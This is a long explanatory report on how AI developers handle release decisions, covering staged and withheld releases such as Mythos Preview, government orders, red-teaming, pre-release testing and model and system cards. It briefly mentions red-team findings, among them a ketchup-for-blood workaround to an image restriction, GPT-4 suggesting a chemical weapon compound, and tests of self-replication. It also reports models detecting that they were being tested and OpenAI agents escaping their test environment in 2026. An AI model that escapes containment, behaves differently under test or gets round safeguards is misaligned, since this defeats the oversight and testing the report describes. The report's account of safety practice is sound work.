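In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21, which all sold access to language models, published joint principles for deploying them. The principles recommended that developers set rules for use and enforce them with measures such as filters, rate limits and approval of applications before launch. OpenAI had been doing much of this for two years, so the principles did not start the practice. They mainly described how companies that sold access already worked, and a company that preferred to give its models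 away had little reason to sign.

Several developers preferred to release their models openly. In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group that set out to build open equivalents of GPT-3 and released a series of them. Hugging Face, which had once waited for OpenAI, coordinated the project behind BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3 that anyone could download from July 2022. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion the following month. Meta at first took a middle course, offering its LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied. Somebody leaked the files within about a week, and in July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2. The leak showed that restricting a release to selected users is fragile when they receive the model itself, because one careless or defiant recipient can make it available to everyone.

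Among companies that kept their models behind an interface, the hardest test of staged release came when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Within days it had more than a million users. Google had built comparable chatbots but had given outsiders little access to them. It announced Bard in February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list in the United States and Britain in March. Google was still releasing in stages, but they now lasted weeks instead of years. It had evidently been able to move faster all along, and did so once waiting meant losing users to a rival.

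### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. The worry was computer security, because Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, and an attacker could use the same skill. No pledge or government order required Anthropic to withhold the model, and Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, had not required it either.

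Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and to more than 40 others, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Access was staged according to who the users were, to give defenders a head start.

The head start soon looked short. The news site Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the British government's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference too small to mean much. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general release, with safeguards.

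A rival was selling a nearly equal model to everyone, which tested Anthropic's commitment to the norm, but the company kept Mythos Preview restricted until June. Anthropic still benefited from the restricted release, because approved users paid high prices once their free credits ran out and organisations were lobbying for access. But it gave up general sales of its best model for about two months, so the norm counts as kept.

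### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, and offered it only to users it had vetted. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), however, the company had launched the vetting programme in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI therefore did not get the idea of vetting users from Anthropic's decision, though that decision may have led OpenAI to release the new model sooner.

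The two companies were also restricting different things. Anthropic withheld its strongest model from everyone outside a chosen group. OpenAI sold its strongest model to the public with safeguards and restricted only the version with some of them removed. It objected in principle to Anthropic's kind of selection, writing that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and planned to give thousands of individuals access after checking their identities. When OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) still described the companies as taking different approaches.

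A month later Anthropic and OpenAI had converged, with Anthropic changing more, to arrangements that resembled OpenAI's existing ones. On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, passed risky questions about security and biology to an older, weaker model. Anthropic lifted those safeguards in Mythos 5 and limited it to a small number of trusted partners. The company was also preparing a formal programme for vetting users, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

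If either company copied the two-tier design, the dates suggest that Anthropic copied OpenAI. But nobody at either company has made a statement as plain as Hugging Face's in 2019, and the two may have arrived at the design independently. Both had a model that was valuable to defenders and dangerous in attackers' hands, and both wanted to sell it. Axios pointed out that selective access let them do so while they were considering stock market listings.

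Other developers provide little evidence either way. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released Grok 4.5 in July, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 the same week. In *AISN #77*, the Center for AI Safety judged both generally less capable than the leading models, so their makers had less reason to hold them back.

### An order and a request

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

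In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It complied with the directive but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they used a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

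The government's side is harder to assess because it had not published the order when lawyers began to analyse it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Export controls normally govern the transfer of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called applying them to the mere use of a model unprecedented.

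The government also did not seem to be applying a general rule. On 22 June OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Axios, in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), could not establish why OpenAI was free to proceed and Anthropic was not, but mentioned reports of personal friction between Anthropic and the administration. OpenAI gave its model only to vetted users, while Fable 5 was open to all, a difference that could justify the order on Fable 5. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users too.

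The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic built a system to detect and block such jailbreaks. Anthropic restored the model the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models, the strongest of which was called Sol, to a small group of partners. It had shown the models to the government and planned a broader launch, but it limited the release at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. But in the same announcement, it described a phased release as its own precaution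 against uses of the model that its tests might have missed. The general release followed on 9 July.

The government requested the GPT-5.6 preview but did not order it, and OpenAI broke no law by asking to go faster. But two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a company whose release it disliked, so its request carried considerable force. Because the government caused the Fable 5 shutdown outright and asked for the GPT-5.6 preview, neither is strong evidence of whether AI companies expect restraint of one another.

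The companies' behaviour after the pressure eased is more informative. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public within two weeks, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 in a day. But Anthropic kept restricting the Mythos line long after the export controls had ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version was still available only to vetted organisations, while the public could use the same underlying model with safeguards as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's self-imposed restriction therefore outlasted those that the government had imposed or requested, which ended when the government withdrew them. However, Anthropic may have kept Mythos restricted partly to avoid another order.

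### Does withholding delay the wrong people?

Critics have objected since 2019 that withholding a model mostly delays careful people. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy had slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text that such models had written. Zellers made a similar complaint. A well-funded attacker can train a substitute, steal one or use a foreign model, whereas a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait.

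*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses this objection mathematically. It assumes that under restriction each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant yearly rate λ. The probability that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), which is also the share of the AI model's usefulness that immediate release would add for that group at that date. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. After one year, release would have added 39 percent of the AI model's usefulness for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. On these figures, the critics are right that restriction hurts defenders more.

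But a third group, opportunistic attackers, has little money or skill and no good route to a substitute, so its λ is close to zero and release gives it nearly the full benefit. If there are many such attackers, restriction can be worthwhile even though it does little to stop a state's intelligence agency. Developers also cannot recall model files once they are released. Commey finds that each of the four policies considered, from tight control to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions, and the rates are assumptions too. The model therefore cannot settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic was right, but it shows what one would have to measure to find out.

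It also helps to explain when a head start like Project Glasswing's works. Chosen defenders benefit only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. Suppose repairs take three months on average, so that μ is 4, and keep λ at 0.95. A head start of two months then succeeds about 45 percent of the time and one of six months about 74 percent. If attackers also need only three months on average, the two-month figure falls to about 37 percent, and no head start, however long, can succeed more than half the time.

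Anthropic's head start lasted about two months, and GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos in the British test within the first month. Attackers may still not have had a substitute by then, because the public version of GPT-5.5 came with safeguards. Part of the head start also remained after Fable 5 came out, since Fable 5 had safeguards too. In 2019 OpenAI could only choose which sizes of GPT-2 to publish, and every published copy was as useful to a propagandist as to a researcher. A company that keeps its model behind an interface can give defenders more than it gives everyone else, as long as its safeguards hold and no rival releases an equal model without safeguards.

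The other defence of withholding GPT-2 was that it would set an example, whether or not the delay itself was useful. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release had achieved little because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Clark argued that the field would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous research and that OpenAI was creating one. This argument persuaded Leahy, but it is difficult to test. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in 2026 looks like the kind of restraint they hoped for, but Anthropic justified it by the model's capabilities, and a company that knew nothing about GPT-2 might have done the same.

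## Testing before release: from invited experts to agreements with government institutes

Anthropic could cite Mythos Preview's capabilities as its reason for holding the model back only because it had tested them first. The other practices also depend on such tests, because a company that does not know what its model can do cannot sensibly stage the release, write the system card or decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

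### What a red-team exercise consists of

A company's own staff usually test a model first, running fixed sets of questions and trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The company then invites outsiders with knowledge its staff lack, such as biologists, computer security specialists and researchers on extremism. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help to validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots.

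What outsiders can find depends on their access. Paying customers get a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests, usually behind filters that block more of them. If testers get the same version, they can learn from a refusal that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. So companies sometimes switch the filters off, or supply a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse. Some let testers read the model's written reasoning, which may show that it detected the test. With even deeper access, testers could retrain the model or examine its internal workings.

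Testers need time because failing to find a dangerous ability means little unless they tried hard to bring it out. They may need to write new tests, give the model tools and rephrase a task many times. If they find something, the company can retrain the model or add a filter, and ideally the testers then try again.

Outside testers normally sign a confidentiality agreement and report to the company, which decides what to fix, what to publish and whether to release the model. Outside testing therefore does not guarantee that the tests are thorough, that the testers are independent or that anyone but the company can stop a release.

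### The exercises before the first pledge

OpenAI's first outside testers were the research partners who received the full GPT-2 in 2019, before the public did. Their work was more academic research than red-teaming. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for bias, and a team at the University of Texas studied how well statistical methods could detect text generated by adapted versions of the model.

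Red-teaming came from the military and computer security. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 paper by Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors, including some at Google, recommended that AI developers adopt it. OpenAI used it on DALL-E 2, an image generator it announced in April 2022. Outside experts started trying to misuse the system about two months before the announcement. They found, for example, that users could get around a restriction on asking for blood by asking for ketchup.

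Two other companies were developing different methods. In February 2022, Google's DeepMind published a way to use one language model to write attacks on another, which exposed tens of thousands of offensive replies. That August, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported paying 324 crowdworkers to provoke an AI assistant in open-ended conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic compared models of three sizes and found that those trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the others showed no clear trend. It also published 38,961 of the attacks and described its procedure in detail, because it hoped that developers would arrive at "shared norms, practices, and technical standards".

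OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. One of them, the chemist Andrew White, told the *Financial Times* that he had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and that the model then suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to have it made. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves. The center judged them ineffective at this, but it could not retrain the model and did not test the final version. The same team, which later became the independent evaluator METR, also tested Anthropic's Claude.

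The borrowing is harder to document than for staged release, since no company wrote that it was "aligning" itself with another. But it is easy to trace the people who moved between companies. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before they helped found Anthropic in 2021, and both co-wrote Anthropic's red-teaming paper. Ethan Perez, the lead author on DeepMind's red-teaming paper, co-wrote it too. Anthropic took the idea of automated attacks from DeepMind's paper as an alternative to its own human ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic used the same outside tester. This fits what DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressure, in which professionals take their idea of good practice to their next employer. All of this happened before companies promised the White House internal and external red-teaming in July 2023, so the pledge recorded an existing practice, though it may have spread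 the practice to companies that had done less.

### Governments become testers

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Five months later, *Politico* reported that most of the companies had still not given the institute access to models before release. Clark told *Politico* that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic did give the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024.

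The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that promised it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. These agreements are a mixed case in the classification used here. They are voluntary, like a joint pledge, but each company made its own with a government body that had staff ready to test the models. This probably helped them work better than the Bletchley promise, because the staff would notice if a company did not provide its next model.

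The American agreements also survived a change of president. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still evaluate safety but focus more on the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the government renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect its own priorities. In May 2026 the government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced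 safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second route by asking companies to share certain models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. LaCasse reported for a privacy professionals' association that an earlier draft had said 90 days. The government decides which models the request covers by measuring their hacking ability against a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets this standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers as assessors because they do not depend on developers' money. This would take longer, but the centers already have cleared staff and secure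 buildings.

Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had finished the testing framework in August. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Meanwhile, the center that did the testing, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, grew weaker in some respects. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it in November as having no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics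 fear that politicians could alter or mute its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Whatever the reason, the lack of published research is a serious loss for the norm, because outsiders could use the joint reports of 2024 to check what companies said about their own models but cannot use test results that stay inside the government.

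### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better behaved than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test for invented facts. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and got more of their answers wrong.

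A rival is in some ways an unusually good tester, because it has expertise, tests the developer may not have thought of, and no reason to be lenient. It may also want to make the other company look bad, although both companies published findings favorable to the other. But the models were already on sale, so the exercise could not delay their release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that same month, and it was not part of the exchange.

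The arrangement also survived a dispute. *Wired* reported at the start of August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still provide access for safety evaluations, which it called standard practice in the industry. Anthropic was stating a norm in nearly Bicchieri's sense, since it was saying what companies could expect of one another even during a dispute.

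### When the tests met a launch date

Most of what outsiders know about shortened testing concerns OpenAI. The first case came less than a year after the company made its promise to the White House. In spring 2024, members of its safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o could launch in May, according to three people quoted in a report carried by the Sun Journal. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testing took one week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, a member of the team responsible confirmed that the schedule was compressed but said that the tests were done.

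In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that short testing periods had become usual at OpenAI. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but now got days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one current tester said. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Under the new schedule, the model would have been released long before then.

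OpenAI answered that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair, because the six months included work to make the model safer as well as tests. Microsoft had also been running a version of GPT-4 in Bing since February 2023, so part of the public was using it before OpenAI released it. Later models came out more often, and many differed less from their predecessors. Even so, automation speeds up known tests much more than it helps a biologist think of new ones, and the complaints came from the testers themselves. In both cases the norm remained, but in a weaker form.

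The third report was about security during the tests. Months before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, two employees had emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) drew on the emails, which makes it stronger evidence than the earlier accounts. According to the version in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the workers said that the company added no security measures in response. According to a summary published alongside the article, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

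The emails show that executives put the schedule above a specific warning, but they don't show that better monitoring would have prevented the escape. They fit the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe at NASA, where people who wanted to wait eventually had to prove that waiting was necessary.

OpenAI then made a large sacrifice in September 2026 by abandoning the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Otago Daily Times reported the reason in its headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). This counts as keeping the norm, though it came after a public scandal, when releasing the model would also have hurt the company.

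None of these reports accuses OpenAI of releasing a model without testing it. Schelling's point about clear lines may explain why, since a company that skips testing has clearly crossed a line, but there is no obvious number of weeks below which testing is too short. Detection was also slow, as the public learned of the GPT-4o schedule about two months after the launch, and only because staff talked. Other companies may have cut their testing without anyone telling a journalist, so OpenAI's prominence in these stories is weak evidence that it tests less than they do.

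### What companies now report

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies and surveyed them about outside testing of their latest models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai responded, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. Anthropic named the British institute's cybersecurity tests and otherwise pointed to its published documents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave the fullest answers.

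| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers include | US and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Deloitte |
| Deepest access given | Helpful-only model without filters, with visible reasoning for those who need it | Model with the filters for the tester's own subject switched off | Helpful-only model without filters |
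| Limits on use | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped |

The companies have converged a good deal, even hiring the same small firms. No company in the table let outsiders retrain a model or inspect its internals, though the survey listed both as options. Two companies said the longest continuous access they gave a tester was more than two weeks (the next option was more than three). That is longer than the days reported in 2025, but it is the maximum, and other testers may have had less.

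Outside testers vary in how independent they are of the companies whose models they test. OpenAI reported that the two government institutes and METR had no financial ties to it and did not depend on it commercially. It did not say this of Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, though it said that none of them had a role in its governance or it in theirs. Google DeepMind pays its testers but says that the payment never depends on their conclusions. Paying testers is defensible, since skilled people cannot work for nothing, but a firm that hopes to be hired to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

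Companies also control much of what testers may publish. Outsiders can write what they like about a released OpenAI model, but need permission to use results from before the release. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post. OpenAI points out that, according to METR, the company's edits in an earlier review did not change METR's conclusions. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what outsiders found and has the final say over it.

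The released model may differ slightly from the one tested. Google DeepMind said in response to the survey that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last safety tests, and had not mentioned them in its published summary.

The institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it used outside testers widely, but gave it only a C+. OpenAI also had worse publicity about rushed tests than its rivals. The ranking is consistent with those complaints, because the reviewers gave credit for the broad programme OpenAI had disclosed, and the complaints were that staff had too little time to carry it out.

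### Who can stop a release

None of these arrangements gave anyone outside the companies the power to stop a release. In April 2026, Hashim complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the public depended on a private company "grading its own homework". Government testers could raise problems they found, but the company still made the final decision. The US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5 that June. Its testing agreement with Anthropic gave it no power to do so.

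Authority inside the companies is not much clearer. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is uncertain whether any body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without executives' consent. The people who run the tests may also lose influence in a reorganisation. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The company denied disbanding the team and said specialists in each area now reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

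### Dangers that come before release

The escape of July 2026 exposed a different weakness, because it happened during testing. A norm that requires tests before public release does not cover the weeks or months when a company's own staff and agents are already using the model. OpenAI said in the survey that outsiders had finished their tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. At least one other company said its outside tests came first.

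METR had already tried another approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. The study was tied to a calendar month rather than a launch, so no launch date could cut into the time available.

After the July attack, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". One company may have copied the other, or both may have been responding to the same scandal. OpenAI announced its version in November, with assessors from four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much narrower than Altman had promised. Assessors from Apollo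 Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, where staff might mention a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It is too early to tell whether it will. The limits matter because the public learned of every shortened test described above through employees and their messages, and an assessor without access to either will mostly see what the company has chosen to show.

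## Model cards and system cards: an academic proposal that companies copied

Outsiders learn about most safety tests from a document that the company publishes with the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the original form of this document in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a one- or two-page record to accompany every released model. They presented the paper at an academic conference in January 2019, but eight of the nine authors worked at Google, so the proposal came from inside the industry as much as from universities.

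"Model Cards for Model Reporting" responded to errors that came to light only after companies had put their models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made errors disproportionately often on darker-skinned women. Companies supplied little or no documentation with their models, so a buyer could hardly have known this in advance.

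Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report a model's performance for each group of people it might affect, and for combinations of those groups. Their example of why combinations matter is a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. A model can likewise perform acceptably for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall, but poorly for darker-skinned women.

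The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Companies could adopt it easily, because Mitchell and colleagues did not require them to reveal proprietary training techniques and accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data. They also gave companies a commercial reason to publish cards, which help potential users choose the right model. They mentioned that American regulators had since 1998 required drug trials to report results by age, race and gender, but they did not ask for a similar law on AI.

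### From the model to the system

A model card describes a single model, which suits a smile detector better than a product built from many parts. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta called model cards a broadly accepted standard but noted that the same image classifier might help one system remove harmful posts and another recommend posts. Its first system card explained how Instagram ranks posts from the accounts a user follows. *System Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Cheema, Adkins and colleagues, describes the idea in more detail and says a system card should show the system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses people's data. In June 2023, Meta announced 22 system cards explaining ranking and recommendations on Facebook and Instagram (Fortune, 2023).

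OpenAI used the name "system card" for a different kind of document. When it previewed DALL-E 2 in April 2022, about six weeks after Meta's announcement, it published a document entitled "Risks and Limitations" in a file called "system-card". The *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, covers 12 kinds of risk, including invented facts, weapons and cyberattacks. In it, OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4 with the one it launched to show what the safeguards had changed, and conceded that they "remain brittle in some cases". In a footnote, OpenAI credited "the concepts of model cards and system cards" as inspiration and cited Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's announcement and the DALL-E 2 document. It repeated the acknowledgement in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

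The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how far the form has moved.

| | Model card as proposed in 2018 | GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Claude Mythos Preview system card, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two pages | About 30 pages before the references | More than 200 pages |
| What it covers | One trained model | The model, its filters, usage rules and monitoring | The model, its safeguards and its conduct as an agent |
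| Main subjects | Intended uses, and accuracy for different groups of people | 12 kinds of risk, and the steps taken before launch | Catastrophic risks, hacking ability, whether the model behaves as intended, its possible welfare, and its capabilities |

Mitchell and colleagues were mainly worried that a model would work badly for some people, so their proposal centered on reporting results for different groups. Those results have become a small part of the document, as the companies that adopted the format grew increasingly worried about what a model that worked well could do.

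### Who adopted cards, and when

| Date | Company | Document | Sign of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Google | Cards for face detection and object detection | Most authors of the proposal worked there |
| November 2019 | OpenAI | Card for GPT-2 | Credits Mitchell and colleagues |
| February 2022 | Meta | System card for Instagram's feed | Builds on Instagram's earlier model cards |
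| February 2023 | Meta | Card for LLaMA | Repeats the proposal's subheadings almost word for word |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Card for Claude 2 | Uses the established name |
| November 2023 | xAI | Card for Grok-1 | Uses the established name |

The evidence of copying is stronger here than for red-teaming, because developers often named their source. OpenAI's short card (about 2,000 characters) for one component of the first DALL-E, released in February 2021, opens with the word "Following" and a link to the proposal. Meta's LLaMA card has the subheadings "Model date", "Model version" and "Where to send questions or comments about the model", all of which appear in the summary by Mitchell and colleagues.

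Most of these cards appeared before the White House pledge of July 2023, in which companies promised to report publicly on their significant models. Anthropic published its Claude 2 card ten days before the pledge, so it may have known the pledge was coming. Later that year, in *Model reporting and information sharing*, it promised a card with every future model. This policy was unilateral, but Anthropic had already signed the pledge, so the promise cannot be credited to copying alone. Anthropic called its Claude 3 document a "model card" in March 2024 and switched to OpenAI's term, "system card", with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

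Companies copied headings much more readily than tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared the results that seven developers reported for leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. Almost all the developers reported scores on the same well-known science, mathematics and programming tests. Most results were missing for nine public tests of safety, fairness and related qualities, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. Stanford HAI notes that the companies run their own safety tests but seldom disclose them in a form that others can compare.

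Lewis's account of conventions would roughly predict this difference. If all companies reported the same safety tests, customers could rank the companies, and some would come last. But reluctance to be ranked may not be the whole explanation. Stanford HAI also points out that fairness is hard to score in general, because a measure that works for a hiring tool may not work in a clinic.

### Who notices a missing card

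Hugging Face did much to make missing cards conspicuous by displaying each model's card on the model's main page. Mitchell joined the company in 2021, after Google had dismissed her, and it now offers a guidebook and a tool for writing cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) also lists lessons on model cards from Code.org and Kaggle, which teach programming and data science. Students who learn to write cards are likely to expect them at work, which is the professional pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described.

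The same study examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least consistently. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate increase in downloads. A developer that gives its model away therefore has a self-interested reason to write a card, though not necessarily to write about the model's limitations.

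When a company sells access to a model through its own website, no other site's page shows a blank space where the model card should be. Journalists and researchers notice missing cards instead, partly because they use them. A 2022 news article preserved by the AI Incident Database quoted OpenAI's admission, in its DALL-E 2 document, that showing off the technology might lead others to invest more in it. The article also reported that OpenAI had let businesses use GPT-3 while scholars were still examining it for bias. A reporter can use the admissions in such a document to question the company, or can report that the document is missing if the company hasn't published one.

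### Three lapses in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as its most intelligent model, but did not publish a model card. The news site TechCrunch reported the omission nine days later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. By calling the release experimental, Google avoided the rule that a new model should come with a card, even though the public could already use it.

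Google published a card on 16 April. Peter Wildeford, who worked at an AI policy think tank, called it "very sparse", and others noticed that it did not mention Google's frontier safety framework. Google added the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

In August, five months after the release, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking its pledge from the 2024 Seoul summit and wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". In response, Google told *TIME* that it was honouring its commitments. It also named three outside testers, whom its updated card had mentioned only as a group, and disclosed that it had given the model to the British government's institute only after releasing it.

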